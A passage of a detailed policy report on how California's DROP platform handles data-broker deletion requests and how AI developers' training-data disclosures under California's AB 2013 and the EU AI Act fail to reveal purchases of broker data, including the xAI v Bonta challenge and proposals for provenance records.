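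Europeans do not seem to get many more replies. In a 2018 study that van Kempen and colleagues cite, researchers sent access requests under the GDPR to 36 companies that track people for advertising, and 58% replied, compared with 57% in the Irvine study. The comparison is rough, because the European study was small, took place in the law's first year and identified people by their browser cookies. It does suggest that a stronger legal right does little to make companies answer requests from people who are not their customers.

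Nobody could repeat the Irvine test in Europe, because the GDPR does not require brokers to register and there is no official list of companies to write to. For this reason, some academics have proposed that Europe copy California's registry. People rarely complain about companies they have never heard of, but a regulator with a list of brokers could ask each one for its legal basis without waiting for a complaint.

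## How California's single deletion request works and where it stops

When a Californian sends a request through DROP, each registered broker must collect it, look for the person in its files and delete what it finds. Brokers may not contact the person to verify the request, so DROP avoids most of the obstacles the Irvine and Stanford researchers met. Residents have been able to sign up since 1 January 2026, but brokers did not have to start processing requests until 1 August.

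DROP works well on records filed under an email address or phone number, but badly on text, images and sound, the main training material for generative AI. It also does not cover a developer that has already bought the data.

### From the form to the broker

The California Department of Technology first checks that the person lives in California, using a separate system, and DROP keeps only the result, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). People therefore have to enter some of their details twice. Anyone who fails the check has ten days to ask for a review.

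The person then enters details that brokers might hold, such as a name, birth date, ZIP code, email address and phone number. DROP immediately hashes these details, turning each into a string of characters. Changing one character of a detail produces a completely different string, so comparing two hashes shows whether the original texts are identical but not how similar they are.

DROP sorts the hashes into six consumer deletion lists:

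| List | A record it could find |
|---|---|
| First name, surname, birth date and ZIP code | A marketing profile |
| Email address | A supermarket loyalty account |
| Phone number | A sales contact |
| Mobile advertising identifier | A phone's location history |
| First name, surname and vehicle identification number | A car's driving record |
| Connected TV identifier | A household's viewing history |

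Each row contains a hash and a code that the broker uses to report what it did. A broker must download every list that fits the data it holds. It may skip a list only if another list would match exactly the same people.

CalPrivacy correctly tells users that brokers never receive their raw data, only hashes of it, but hashing protects some details better than others. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds. A dishonest broker could therefore recover the phone numbers on the list, including those of people it had never heard of. Phone numbers are protected mostly by the regulation, which forbids brokers to sell the lists or use them for anything except deletion requests.

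### A worked match

CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations* uses the name Björn O'Connor-López to show how a broker must prepare its records. Suppose that he was born on 12 January 1990 and lives in ZIP code 95811, which are the regulation's sample date and ZIP code, and that he has entered these details in DROP. A broker that holds the same details about him would do the following:

1. It standardises the record by putting letters into lower case, replacing accented letters with plain ones and removing punctuation and spaces. The name becomes bjornoconnorlopez, the date becomes 19900112, and 95811-6213 is shortened to 95811.
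2. It hashes the first name (bjorn), the surname (oconnorlopez), the date and the ZIP code separately. This gives four strings of 44 characters each, which we can call A, B, C and D.
3. It joins them, without spaces, into one string of 176 characters, ABCD.
4. It hashes ABCD, which gives a final string of 44 characters, E.
5. It looks for E in the deletion list. DROP has put the details that Björn entered through the same steps, so E is there and the broker has found him.

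CalPrivacy's *Working with the data*, a technical guide for brokers, shows the actual hashes for a fictional person named Danielle Johnson. Her first name becomes `5dUD1FgiKcTJq+JQ5JZUdlyIXrSbtJ338YYbt5/HNG4=`, and the second hash, which represents all four details, is `PQOfn1RffEKmqMmNAzDKKaoZCwxWbQZkQzPWmQo9REA=`.

Now suppose Björn recently moved from 95814 and the broker still has his old ZIP code. A, B and C are the same as before, but D is different, so the joined string is different and its hash looks nothing like E. The broker finds no match. It cannot see that three of the four details agreed, because the list contains only E. A change of surname, a wrong birth date or the spelling "Bjoern", a common way to write the name without the accent, would have the same effect.

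This test is stricter than the ones brokers may use to build profiles. The surname, initial and address that linked a blood-glucose meter to Denise Halvorsen's profile would not be enough to find her through DROP. The strictness is justified because a looser test would delete the records of people who never asked. But as a result, a broker can be confident enough to sell a record about someone and still be unable to match it to that person's deletion request.

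The old ZIP code prevents a match only on the list that uses ZIP codes. If the broker also has Björn's email address, it will find him on the email list and must delete everything it has linked to that address, including the record with the old ZIP code. DROP should work best against brokers with the fullest profiles, because they have the most identifiers to match.

Email addresses can also fail to match, because the technical guide tells brokers to keep dots and plus signs. For example, denise+shop@example.com does not match denise@example.com, even if both deliver to the same inbox. Matching non-English names depends on a conversion table, and CalPrivacy (2026) added more characters to it on 19 November, more than three months after brokers began processing requests. Before then, brokers may have missed some people because they converted a name differently.

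### Records that the lists cannot find

None of the six lists includes street addresses, although names and addresses are among the oldest things brokers sell. If another broker held only Donald Halvorsen's warranty card, with an initial, a surname and an address, he could not get it deleted through DROP. The lists also leave out social media usernames and IP addresses, which identify home connections.

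Location data is easier to match in theory, but a company that collected it through a weather app may know a phone only by its advertising identifier, so the phone's owner has to find that identifier and enter it in DROP. The field is optional, and many people probably leave it blank. Owners can also reset the identifier, and a request that contains only the new one will not match records filed under the old one.

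Text, images and audio are harder still to match to a deletion request. Suppose a broker sells an archive of forum posts filed by username, and one post says that Björn O'Connor-López of Sacramento has just lost his job. Matching against the name list also requires a birth date and ZIP code, which the post doesn't contain. The broker can correctly report that it found no match and then sell the post to a model developer. The same applies to a photograph of his face or a recording of his voice, because no list contains faces or voices.

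The broker would have to delete the post if it had stored his email address with the account, since the post would then be information associated with a matched identifier. Deletion therefore depends largely on how each broker organises its files. The problem is likely to be worst at brokers such as Brandwatch, Meltwater and Socialgist, which deal in this kind of material and reported selling to AI developers.

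CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a draft from August, would require brokers to compare identifiers "irrespective of where or how it is maintained". This might oblige a broker to search the body of a message for email addresses and phone numbers, which a simple program can do. The requirement would not help with names in running text, because matching a name to the list would still require the other details.

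### What counts as deletion

When a broker finds a match, it must delete all the personal information attached to the identifier, including inferences. If Denise's email address matched, the broker would have to delete her purchases and location history, its estimate of her income, and the diabetes entry that came from her father's warranty card. The broker may keep exempt data and anything it collected as a first party. General Motors, for example, is a registered broker but would not have to delete the driving data it collected from its own customers.

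As with a CCPA request, the broker can erase the data permanently, de-identify it or merge it into statistics. It can also leave data in a backup until the broker restores the backup or uses it commercially.

De-identification matters most for AI training. A broker could remove Denise's name, email address and phone number and keep a row describing a woman in her forties in Sacramento who buys vegetarian food and cat litter. If nobody could reasonably link the row to her, the broker could sell it to a developer. A model that predicts what people buy would learn almost as much from this row as from the original, because it learns from the connection between age, place and purchases. The regulation also does not mention statistical models the broker has already fitted to her data. Removing her influence from a trained model is a separate problem.

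The broker reports one of four statuses for each identifier, and the person can look them up with a code called a DROP ID:

| Status | What the broker found | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | A match with one person | Delete everything that is not exempt |
| Record opted out of sale | A match with several people | Stop selling or sharing data about all of them |
| Record exempted | A match, but all the data is exempt | Nothing |
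| Record not found | No match | Check for the person in data it collects later |

If Denise gave DROP only the landline number she shares with her father and brother, the broker would match it to three people and could not tell which one had made the request. It would keep all three files but stop selling them, so her father and brother would be opted out without having asked. If she gave an email address that only she uses, the broker would delete her file.

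"Record deleted" does not show whether the broker erased the data or de-identified it, or whether it kept exempt data about the same person. "Record not found" can mean that the broker has nothing, or that its file did not match because it lists an old ZIP code.

### The 45-day cycle and new data

Brokers must download new requests at least once every 45 days and then have up to 45 days to process them and report back. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* counts the day of the download as day 1, so a broker that downloaded its lists on 1 August had to download them again by 14 September. If Denise had signed up on 2 August, the broker might not have seen her request until that second download, and could have kept selling her record until then. It might not have reported a result until 28 October.

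People who signed up in January waited seven months for processing to begin. The deletion rules did not stop brokers from selling their data during that time, so a developer could have bought it.

A deletion request stays in force until the person cancels it. The broker keeps a suppression list containing the minimum information it needs to recognise people who have asked for deletion, and it must check new records against this list before selling or sharing them. For example, if the broker buys another year of purchases from Denise's supermarket, it must remove her before it sells the file. If it previously reported that it had no record of her, it must change the status to "deleted". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which co-sponsored the Delete Act, treats the ban on selling new data as a separate protection from deletion in *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026).

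A broker must check records against the suppression list before selling them, but not before every use. It could apparently train its own scoring model on newly bought records before checking them, as long as it met the 45-day deadline for deleting any matches.

### Who else has to delete

A broker must pass deletions on to its service providers and contractors, companies that process data for it under contract, such as a cloud storage firm. The regulation does not require the broker to tell companies that bought the data.

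| Who has a copy of the record | Does a DROP request reach it? |
|---|---|
| The broker | Yes, if an identifier matches |
| The broker's cloud storage firm | Yes, the broker must tell it to delete |
| Another registered broker that bought the record | Yes, through its own download from DROP |
| An unregistered broker | No |
| An insurer or advertiser that bought the record | No |
| A model developer that bought the record | No |

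The answers for insurers, advertisers and developers assume that these companies are not registered brokers. A developer that bought Denise's record in June 2026 can therefore keep it after the broker has deleted its own copy. DROP does not notify the developer of her request or notify her that the developer has the record. It also does not affect any model the developer has already trained on the record.

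The CCPA goes further in this respect, because a business that deletes data must normally notify anyone it sold the data to. In principle, a request to Denise's supermarket should therefore reach the broker that bought her purchase history. CalPrivacy's *LOCKED Series* (2025), a guide for consumers, covers brokers separately, under the Delete Act. According to DataGrail's *CalPrivacy Answers Brokers' Biggest Questions*, a CalPrivacy lawyer told brokers that DROP requests are not CCPA requests and follow their own rules.

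The CCPA's deletion right does not cover records that a company bought, so its duty to notify buyers of a deletion request does little to remove data that came through a broker. The Delete Act covers records that a broker bought but does not require the broker to notify its own buyers.

One argument for leaving buyers out is that a broker with thousands of customers would have to send each of them regular notices, which would give many more companies a way to identify people who want privacy. But the broker could limit each notice to the people whose records that customer had bought, so the customer would learn little new. To do this, the broker would need to know which customer received which records. The August draft would require brokers to keep, for at least six years, a list of the service providers and contractors that receive suppression data, but it does not require a similar list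 of buyers.

After the broker deletes Denise's record, a developer that receives a new file every month and replaces the old one will lose the record too. A developer that adds each new file to the previous ones, or that bought only once, will still have it.

### How many Californians have signed up

About 18,000 people sent requests in the first 48 hours, and CalPrivacy (2026) counted more than 176,000 by late January, or 0.4% of California's roughly 39.5 million residents. By 27 February there were 242,000, far more than the agency had expected (White, 2026, *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*).

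Growth then slowed. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported 300,000 sign-ups on 2 June, and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) reported 325,000 on 10 July. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 by 25 August, so about 175,000 people joined in the weeks around the start of processing.

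By 24 November, the date of the latest count, over 600,000 people had made a request, or about 1.5% of residents. That is far more than the few thousand requests a typical broker reported for 2024. But even if every broker complied fully, a file covering all Californians would lose only that 1.5%, and the remaining records would be just as useful for training a model.

### The first results

By early October, 99% of users had had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. CalPrivacy's FAQ page describes these as results from the first three months, but the page appeared on 6 October, only 66 days after processing began.

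Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on the blog of the privacy app company Sirveil, quotes two later announcements by the agency. On 12 October, the agency said that more than 150 of the over 660 brokers that receive requests had made deletions for a typical user, and that brokers had reported deleting almost 100 million profiles. On 24 November, after the 90-day mark on 30 October, it said the average was over 200 deletions per user.

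The rise from 150 to 200 does not necessarily show progress. As Tobin points out, the 150 are brokers and the 200 are deletions, and one figure is for a typical user while the other is an average. A broker reports a separate status for each identifier, so it may report one deletion for Denise's email address and another for her phone number. If the agency counts these separately, 200 deletions could come from far fewer than 200 brokers.

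Even so, the results suggest that brokers hold more data than they admitted when people wrote to them individually. In the Irvine test, only about 5% of brokers sent the researcher any data, while a typical DROP user got deletions from about 23%. The extra identifiers that DROP supplies and the limits of a one-person test may explain part of the difference, but some brokers that told the researcher they had nothing may not have searched thoroughly.

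Brokers report all these results themselves. A broker reports "record deleted" whether it deletes one phone number or a 58-page profile. Tobin asks CalPrivacy to publish the number of reports for each status, which would show how often brokers fail to find people or claim an exemption. A high rate of "record not found" among brokers that sell text would be useful evidence about the posts and messages that DROP misses.

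### Audits from 2028

The Delete Act requires each broker to undergo an independent audit every three years, starting from 1 January 2028 (CalPrivacy, *Invitation for Preliminary Comments*, 2026). The August draft would require brokers that operate at any time between August 2026 and the end of 2027 to complete their first audit report by 1 November 2028. The report would cover the two years from 1 August 2026. A company that becomes a broker later would have its first audit after a year.

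These dates could still change. CalPrivacy formally began making the audit rules on 13 November 2026 and will hold a public hearing on 6 January 2027, according to its *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026). In the meantime, the agency can investigate brokers itself, and a broker that fails to delete data can owe $200 per request for each day of delay.

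Tobin suggests that auditors check a sample of "record deleted" reports against what the broker still holds. They should also check a sample of "record not found" reports, since a broker that wanted to keep its data could falsely claim that nothing matched. This is practical because a broker can ask to download the complete deletion list again for an audit. An auditor could then hash the broker's records independently and compare the matches with the broker's reports.

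The August draft defines the audit as a check on how a broker processes deletion requests. Auditors would therefore probably not examine whether the broker answered truthfully in the registry about selling to AI developers, or what its buyers did with the data. The draft would, however, require a broker that discovers a mistake in its registry entry after January to withdraw the entry and submit a correct one.

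## What developers must disclose about their training data

A DROP request does not reach a developer that has already bought a record, so anyone trying to find out which developers hold broker data must rely on what developers publish. California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both require a public summary of training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledge in their summaries that they obtain data from other companies, but they do not name the sellers.

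### California's twelve items

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of the training data on their websites before releasing such a system or a substantial modification of one.

The summary must cover twelve items. Three of them could expose a purchase from a broker:

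- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets
- whether the datasets include personal information, as the CCPA defines it

A developer that answered these items fully for every dataset would show who sold it and whether it described identifiable people. Developers must also give the collection period and the date they first used the datasets, which could help date a sale. The other items cover topics such as copyright, cleaning, the number of data points and the use of AI-generated (synthetic) data.

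One of the twelve items covers personal information, and another covers aggregate consumer information, which is statistics about groups of people. The CCPA does not treat a de-identified record as either. If a broker took Denise's name off her purchase history and sold the row, the developer could truthfully answer no on both items, but it would still have to disclose that it had purchased a dataset.

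It is unclear how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup points out that legislators replaced a stricter requirement, a "description of each dataset", with this phrase. The firm thinks that a single summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the purpose of the law. Suppose a developer trained on a news archive, a set of medical textbooks and a broker's household profiles. It could truthfully list all three suppliers and say that it bought some of the data and that some of the data includes personal information. A reader could not tell whether the personal information came from the broker or from the news archive.

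California may also find the law hard to enforce. It contains no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The legal news site Mondaq notes that it also sets no penalty. The Attorney General would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

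The law applies to many developers besides the largest. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify another company's model to check whether the law covers them. A travel company that fine-tuned a downloaded model on purchased customer profiles and offered it to the public would probably have to publish a summary of its training data. But the law does not create a central list of these summaries, so a person would have to know about the company's model to look for its summary.

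The law covers only systems for members of the public, so a company that trains an assistant for its own staff can keep its data sources private. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is security. That exemption would probably cover fraud detection, one of the likelier uses for a broker's identity data.

### What the companies have published in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has only five paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the law's items one by one. Meta has a page that covers all twelve items without mentioning the law. The table shows how the three companies handle the items related to data brokers.

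| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, third-party partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public internet data, third parties, labelling services, users who opted in, data made internally | Public data, licensed data, Meta's own products |
| Purchased or licensed | No direct answer | Some data comes through commercial arrangements | Some datasets are purchased or licensed |
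| Personal information | Some data may include it | Present "incidentally" in data from the internet | May include details that people share on Meta's products or with its AI |

OpenAI writes that it uses data "that we partner with third parties to access". A partnership could involve payment, an exchange of services or free access, so readers can't tell from this statement whether OpenAI bought any of the data.

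In these answers, Anthropic describes personal information in web pages and Meta describes personal information from its own users, but neither says whether the datasets it bought contain any. However, an Anthropic help page about model training lists datasets obtained under commercial agreements among the sources that may contain personal data.

Google has also published documentation under AB 2013, according to Mondaq. Google says on a page about its partnerships that it trains primarily on publicly available web data, such as blog posts and forums. It has also bought private data, including the Spirit Airlines archive.

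xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has published a summary while suing to block the law. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, calls the documents from xAI and OpenAI similarly vague to Anthropic's, which was the main subject of the review. An AI detector classified Anthropic's whole document as machine-written. That doesn't make any statement in it wrong, but Johnston also found gaps that matter more:

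- Anthropic gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion in 2024. In a later European summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic itself chose the range above 10 trillion.
- Anthropic refers readers to the documentation of each model for the period of data collection. Johnston checked the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 and found no such period.
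- Anthropic lists only general categories of source and does not mention the printed books that it bought and scanned.

Johnston still considers Anthropic's document the most detailed of the group on many measures.

The companies can reply that the law asks only for a high-level summary, and that competitors could learn from anything more specific. This is a reasonable defence for withholding a supplier's name, but a poor one for not saying whether the developer bought any data at all. Meta disclosed whether it had in one sentence, without revealing anything a competitor could use.

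### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires every developer (or "provider") of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement covers every stage of training and also applies to models that anyone can download for free.

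The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets, such as Common Crawl | The name and a link |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Yes or no, and whether the content is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets, such as data from "data intermediaries" | Yes or no, the kind of content, and names only if they are already public |
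| Websites that the provider crawled | The top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
| Data from users | Yes or no, and the services that collected it |

Data bought from a broker would normally count as a private dataset. If the dataset is not publicly known, the provider only has to describe it in general terms. The description should indicate the nature of the content, and the Commission gives personal data as an example. The provider does not have to name the seller of a confidential dataset.

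The Commission says it asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the deals and so already know about them. This reasoning applies to a newspaper that licenses its archive, but not to the people in a broker's file, who signed nothing, even though the Commission also hopes the summaries will help people use their data protection rights.

A provider might report a broker's file as licensed data. European law gives some makers of databases a right separate from copyright, so a broker that compiled a file could argue that it is the rightsholder. The provider would then have to disclose only that it had licensed data and the kind of content, without describing the file.

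The template is stricter about websites. A provider that crawled a people-search site heavily enough would have to list its domain. But if the same pages came from Common Crawl, the provider would only have to name Common Crawl.

Small public datasets can also go unnamed. The template defines a large dataset as one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name a dataset of less than 300 billion tokens. A copied voter list with 200 tokens on each of 250 million people would come to 50 billion tokens, which is below that threshold.

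The mandatory part of the form does not cover data that a model only looks up while answering. If Claude queries PitchBook's database for a customer, for example, Anthropic does not have to report the data unless the model also learns from it.

The disclosure duty has applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to investigate and penalise providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form properly, but the Commission does not expect it to check whether particular content went into a model. A false answer about a broker's dataset would therefore be difficult to catch.

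### What European summaries contain

Few companies published summaries of their training data until enforcement was close. By early 2026 only four providers had, all with small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that companies were waiting for someone else to publish first, since nobody could fine them before August.

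The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has collected the summaries. It had found 39 by 7 August, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but don't seem to have one. It reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The lab has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark both got C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. The French company Pleias got A+ for both. Pleias trains on openly available data, so it has no confidential suppliers to protect. A company that buys private data would find it harder to get the same grades without breaking its contracts.

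OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that they had obtained private datasets from third parties other than licensed rightsholders:

- In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company reports text, images, video and audio. It describes them as data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts".
- In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the company reports text and images "covering diverse domains and content types".
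- In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark, the company repeats the sentence that it uses to describe its training data as a whole. The sentence covers public data and information from Meta's own products, which are not private datasets from third parties.

None of them names a supplier or states whether the private datasets include personal data. OpenAI says, in its answers on public datasets and user data, that it filters training data to reduce personal information. It does not repeat this in its answer on private datasets, though the filters may apply there too.

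Even so, a more specific form can lead developers to disclose more detail. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 includes "acquired physical texts", apparently the scanned books that Johnston did not find in the California document. The European template has a separate question about other sources of data and gives material digitised by the provider as an example, while AB 2013 lets developers decide how to divide up their sources.

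The template requires providers to list the websites they crawled, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had done so. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, describes types of website but names none, so nobody can use these summaries to check whether OpenAI crawled Whitepages or Spokeo.

### Tracing one sale from both ends

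Brokers report selling to AI developers, and developers report buying private data, so it should be possible to match the two sets of disclosures. Socialgist and OpenAI make a good test. Socialgist, which sells forum posts, is one of the 32 brokers that reported selling to AI developers. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is recent and follows the EU's template. There is no evidence that the two companies did business with each other, but the test is whether their public disclosures could show it if they had.

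| Detail of a sale | Socialgist's registry entry | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Other company | A developer of generative AI | Unnamed third parties |
| Date | The past year, so roughly 2025 | Data collected up to August 2026 |
| Data sold | Not linked to any buyer | Text, images, video and audio |
| Amount | Not given | More than 10 trillion tokens of text from all sources together |
| Purpose | Not given | Training |

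Only two of these details can be compared, the type of buyer and the dates, and neither narrows the search. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller companies all develop generative AI. The dates overlap, as they would for almost any purchase in 2025. The public answers rule out none of the 96 possible pairs of California's 32 brokers and the three developers above.

Broker reports and developer summaries also cover different sets of companies. A broker has to report a sale to a company that builds generative AI only for its own staff, but that company does not have to publish a summary under AB 2013. A developer's private datasets may also come from a training-data vendor that is not registered as a broker. Some sales will therefore appear in only one of the two records.

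A resident of Oregon or Minnesota could ask Socialgist for its buyers' names, but a reply naming OpenAI would not prove that GPT-6 Astra was trained on the posts.

A sale is much easier to trace when one document names both parties. In Google's purchase of the Spirit Airlines archive, the bankruptcy court's records identify the seller, the buyer, the price and the planned use. If Google trains a general-purpose model on the archive and offers that model in the EU, its training-data summary could confirm that use. If the archive counts as another private dataset, Google would have to list it because it is publicly known. But Spirit probably owned the copyright in much of its staff's writing, and if Google treated the deal as a licence from a rightsholder, it could simply answer yes to the question on licences.

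Most direct sales would be traceable if either the broker named the buyer or the developer named the seller in one extra disclosure field. CalPrivacy could also collect buyers' names from brokers and suppliers' names from developers in confidence, then compare the two lists. This would catch brokers that wrongly deny selling to AI developers and avoid most company objections to publication. Sales through vendors would need a fuller record that stays with the data.

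### The case against AB 2013

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that trade secrets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land describes an example from the complaint in which OpenAI learns that xAI used an important dataset that OpenAI lacks, and would almost certainly get it too.

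In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. A company's selection of other people's material can be a trade secret, however, so this objection does not defeat xAI's claim on its own. A better reply is that the law may not require xAI to reveal its selection. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face", and a rival would learn almost nothing from a general summary like OpenAI's.

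xAI's example works best for exactly the information needed to trace a broker's sale. A broker can sell the same file to anyone, so a rival that learned the broker's name could order a copy the next day. If courts accept the argument, California could probably still require developers to state that they bought personal data, but might not be able to make them publish the seller's name without compensation.

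**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more lenient about rules on commercial speech, especially those that require a company to state plain facts about its product. Food labels are the usual example, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces laws like AB 2013 partly to academics who wanted "nutrition facts for AI". If the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires count as commercial speech, California needs a much weaker justification for requiring them.

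The state argues that the required disclosures are "classic commercial speech" because they will help consumers choose between models, according to the filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI disagrees. Part of the dispute is whether commercial speech has to propose a sale, which a list of data sources does not do. In *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a brief from outside parties, lawyers argue that commercial speech includes more than sales proposals.

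The state's argument would be stronger if the published summaries were more useful. Knowing that OpenAI and Anthropic both use public data, partners' data and synthetic data probably doesn't help a consumer choose between them. But vague summaries also weaken xAI's claim that the law causes serious harm.

A law must give people a fair idea of what it requires. xAI argued that AB 2013 is too vague to meet this standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The law does not define "high-level," which gives the argument some force. But the argument is in tension with xAI's trade-secret claim, because if it is unclear whether the law requires details, it is also unclear whether xAI would have to reveal any secrets. xAI could reply that a company facing an unclear law may disclose more than it has to, just to be safe.

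In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continues. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win, and the judge found that xAI had not shown this. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, so AI Law Wiki overstates the ruling when it says that it upheld the law.

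xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

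Several groups filed briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control. Its support matters because free-speech groups often oppose laws that compel speech, but its brief addresses only the First Amendment claim, not trade secrets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

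The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). If xAI wins at this stage, California could not enforce the law against the company while the case continues. The law would still apply to other developers, though they could quickly ask for the same protection.

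A November ruling on a different Californian disclosure law suggests that the Ninth Circuit may treat some required disclosures differently from others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on reporting indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. AB 2013 mostly concerns facts that a developer should know about its own datasets, so it looks closer to the part the court allowed. But emissions reports do not raise the same trade-secret problem, and the ruling is little guide to whether a state can demand suppliers' names.

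### Whether federal law overrides the state

No federal action had overridden AB 2013 by the end of November 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That normally takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorised or a court ruling.

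The Justice Department has intervened in another xAI case, a suit filed in April 2026 against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. That law requires companies to assess the effects of systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling against it would not automatically apply to a law about training-data summaries. But some of the constitutional arguments could apply to both laws.

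A national standard that required developers to report their suppliers, even in confidence, would help trace broker data more than AB 2013 does now. If the standard required less than AB 2013 and overrode state laws, Californians would lose the disclosure about purchased datasets. Developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe would still have to fill in the EU's form, because American law cannot remove that duty.

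## Whether provenance records for training data could work

Broker registries and training-data summaries describe the two ends of a sale, but neither identifies the data sold. A provenance record would stay attached to the data and show where it came from, on what terms it was obtained, and what each owner did to it. Companies could keep such a record for most of the route from a broker to a developer. The record becomes much less useful once a developer blends or rewrites the data, and it depends on companies filling it in truthfully.

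Engineers already keep a record called lineage, which is narrower than provenance and covers a dataset's sources, changes and destinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that provenance also covers who created the data, under what authority and with what rights. A broker's lineage log might show that a column of purchases came from file 17 on 3 March, but only a provenance record would show whether the shoppers had agreed to the sale.

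### What the record would need

Six fields would be enough to follow one person's data:

| Field | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A hash of the file and a random number for each row |
| Origin | Who collected the data, from whom and when |
| Legal basis | Consent or another basis, the uses it allows and when it ends |
| Transformations | Each merge, filter, prediction or rewrite, with the rows that went in and came out |
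| Transfers | Seller, buyer, date and purpose, with both companies' signatures |
| Deletion route | Where each owner sends and receives deletion notices |

Most existing documentation lacks the row numbers. Data cards, a common kind of summary, track only the dataset as a whole, according to *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026). For example, a card describing purchases by 200,000 shoppers does not help anyone find one shopper's records.

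Software can track individual rows of data through processing. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that records which input rows produced which output rows at each step. By combining these records, the system can list every final row that derives from a given original row. A company could use it to check that a finished dataset contains only data from people who consented.

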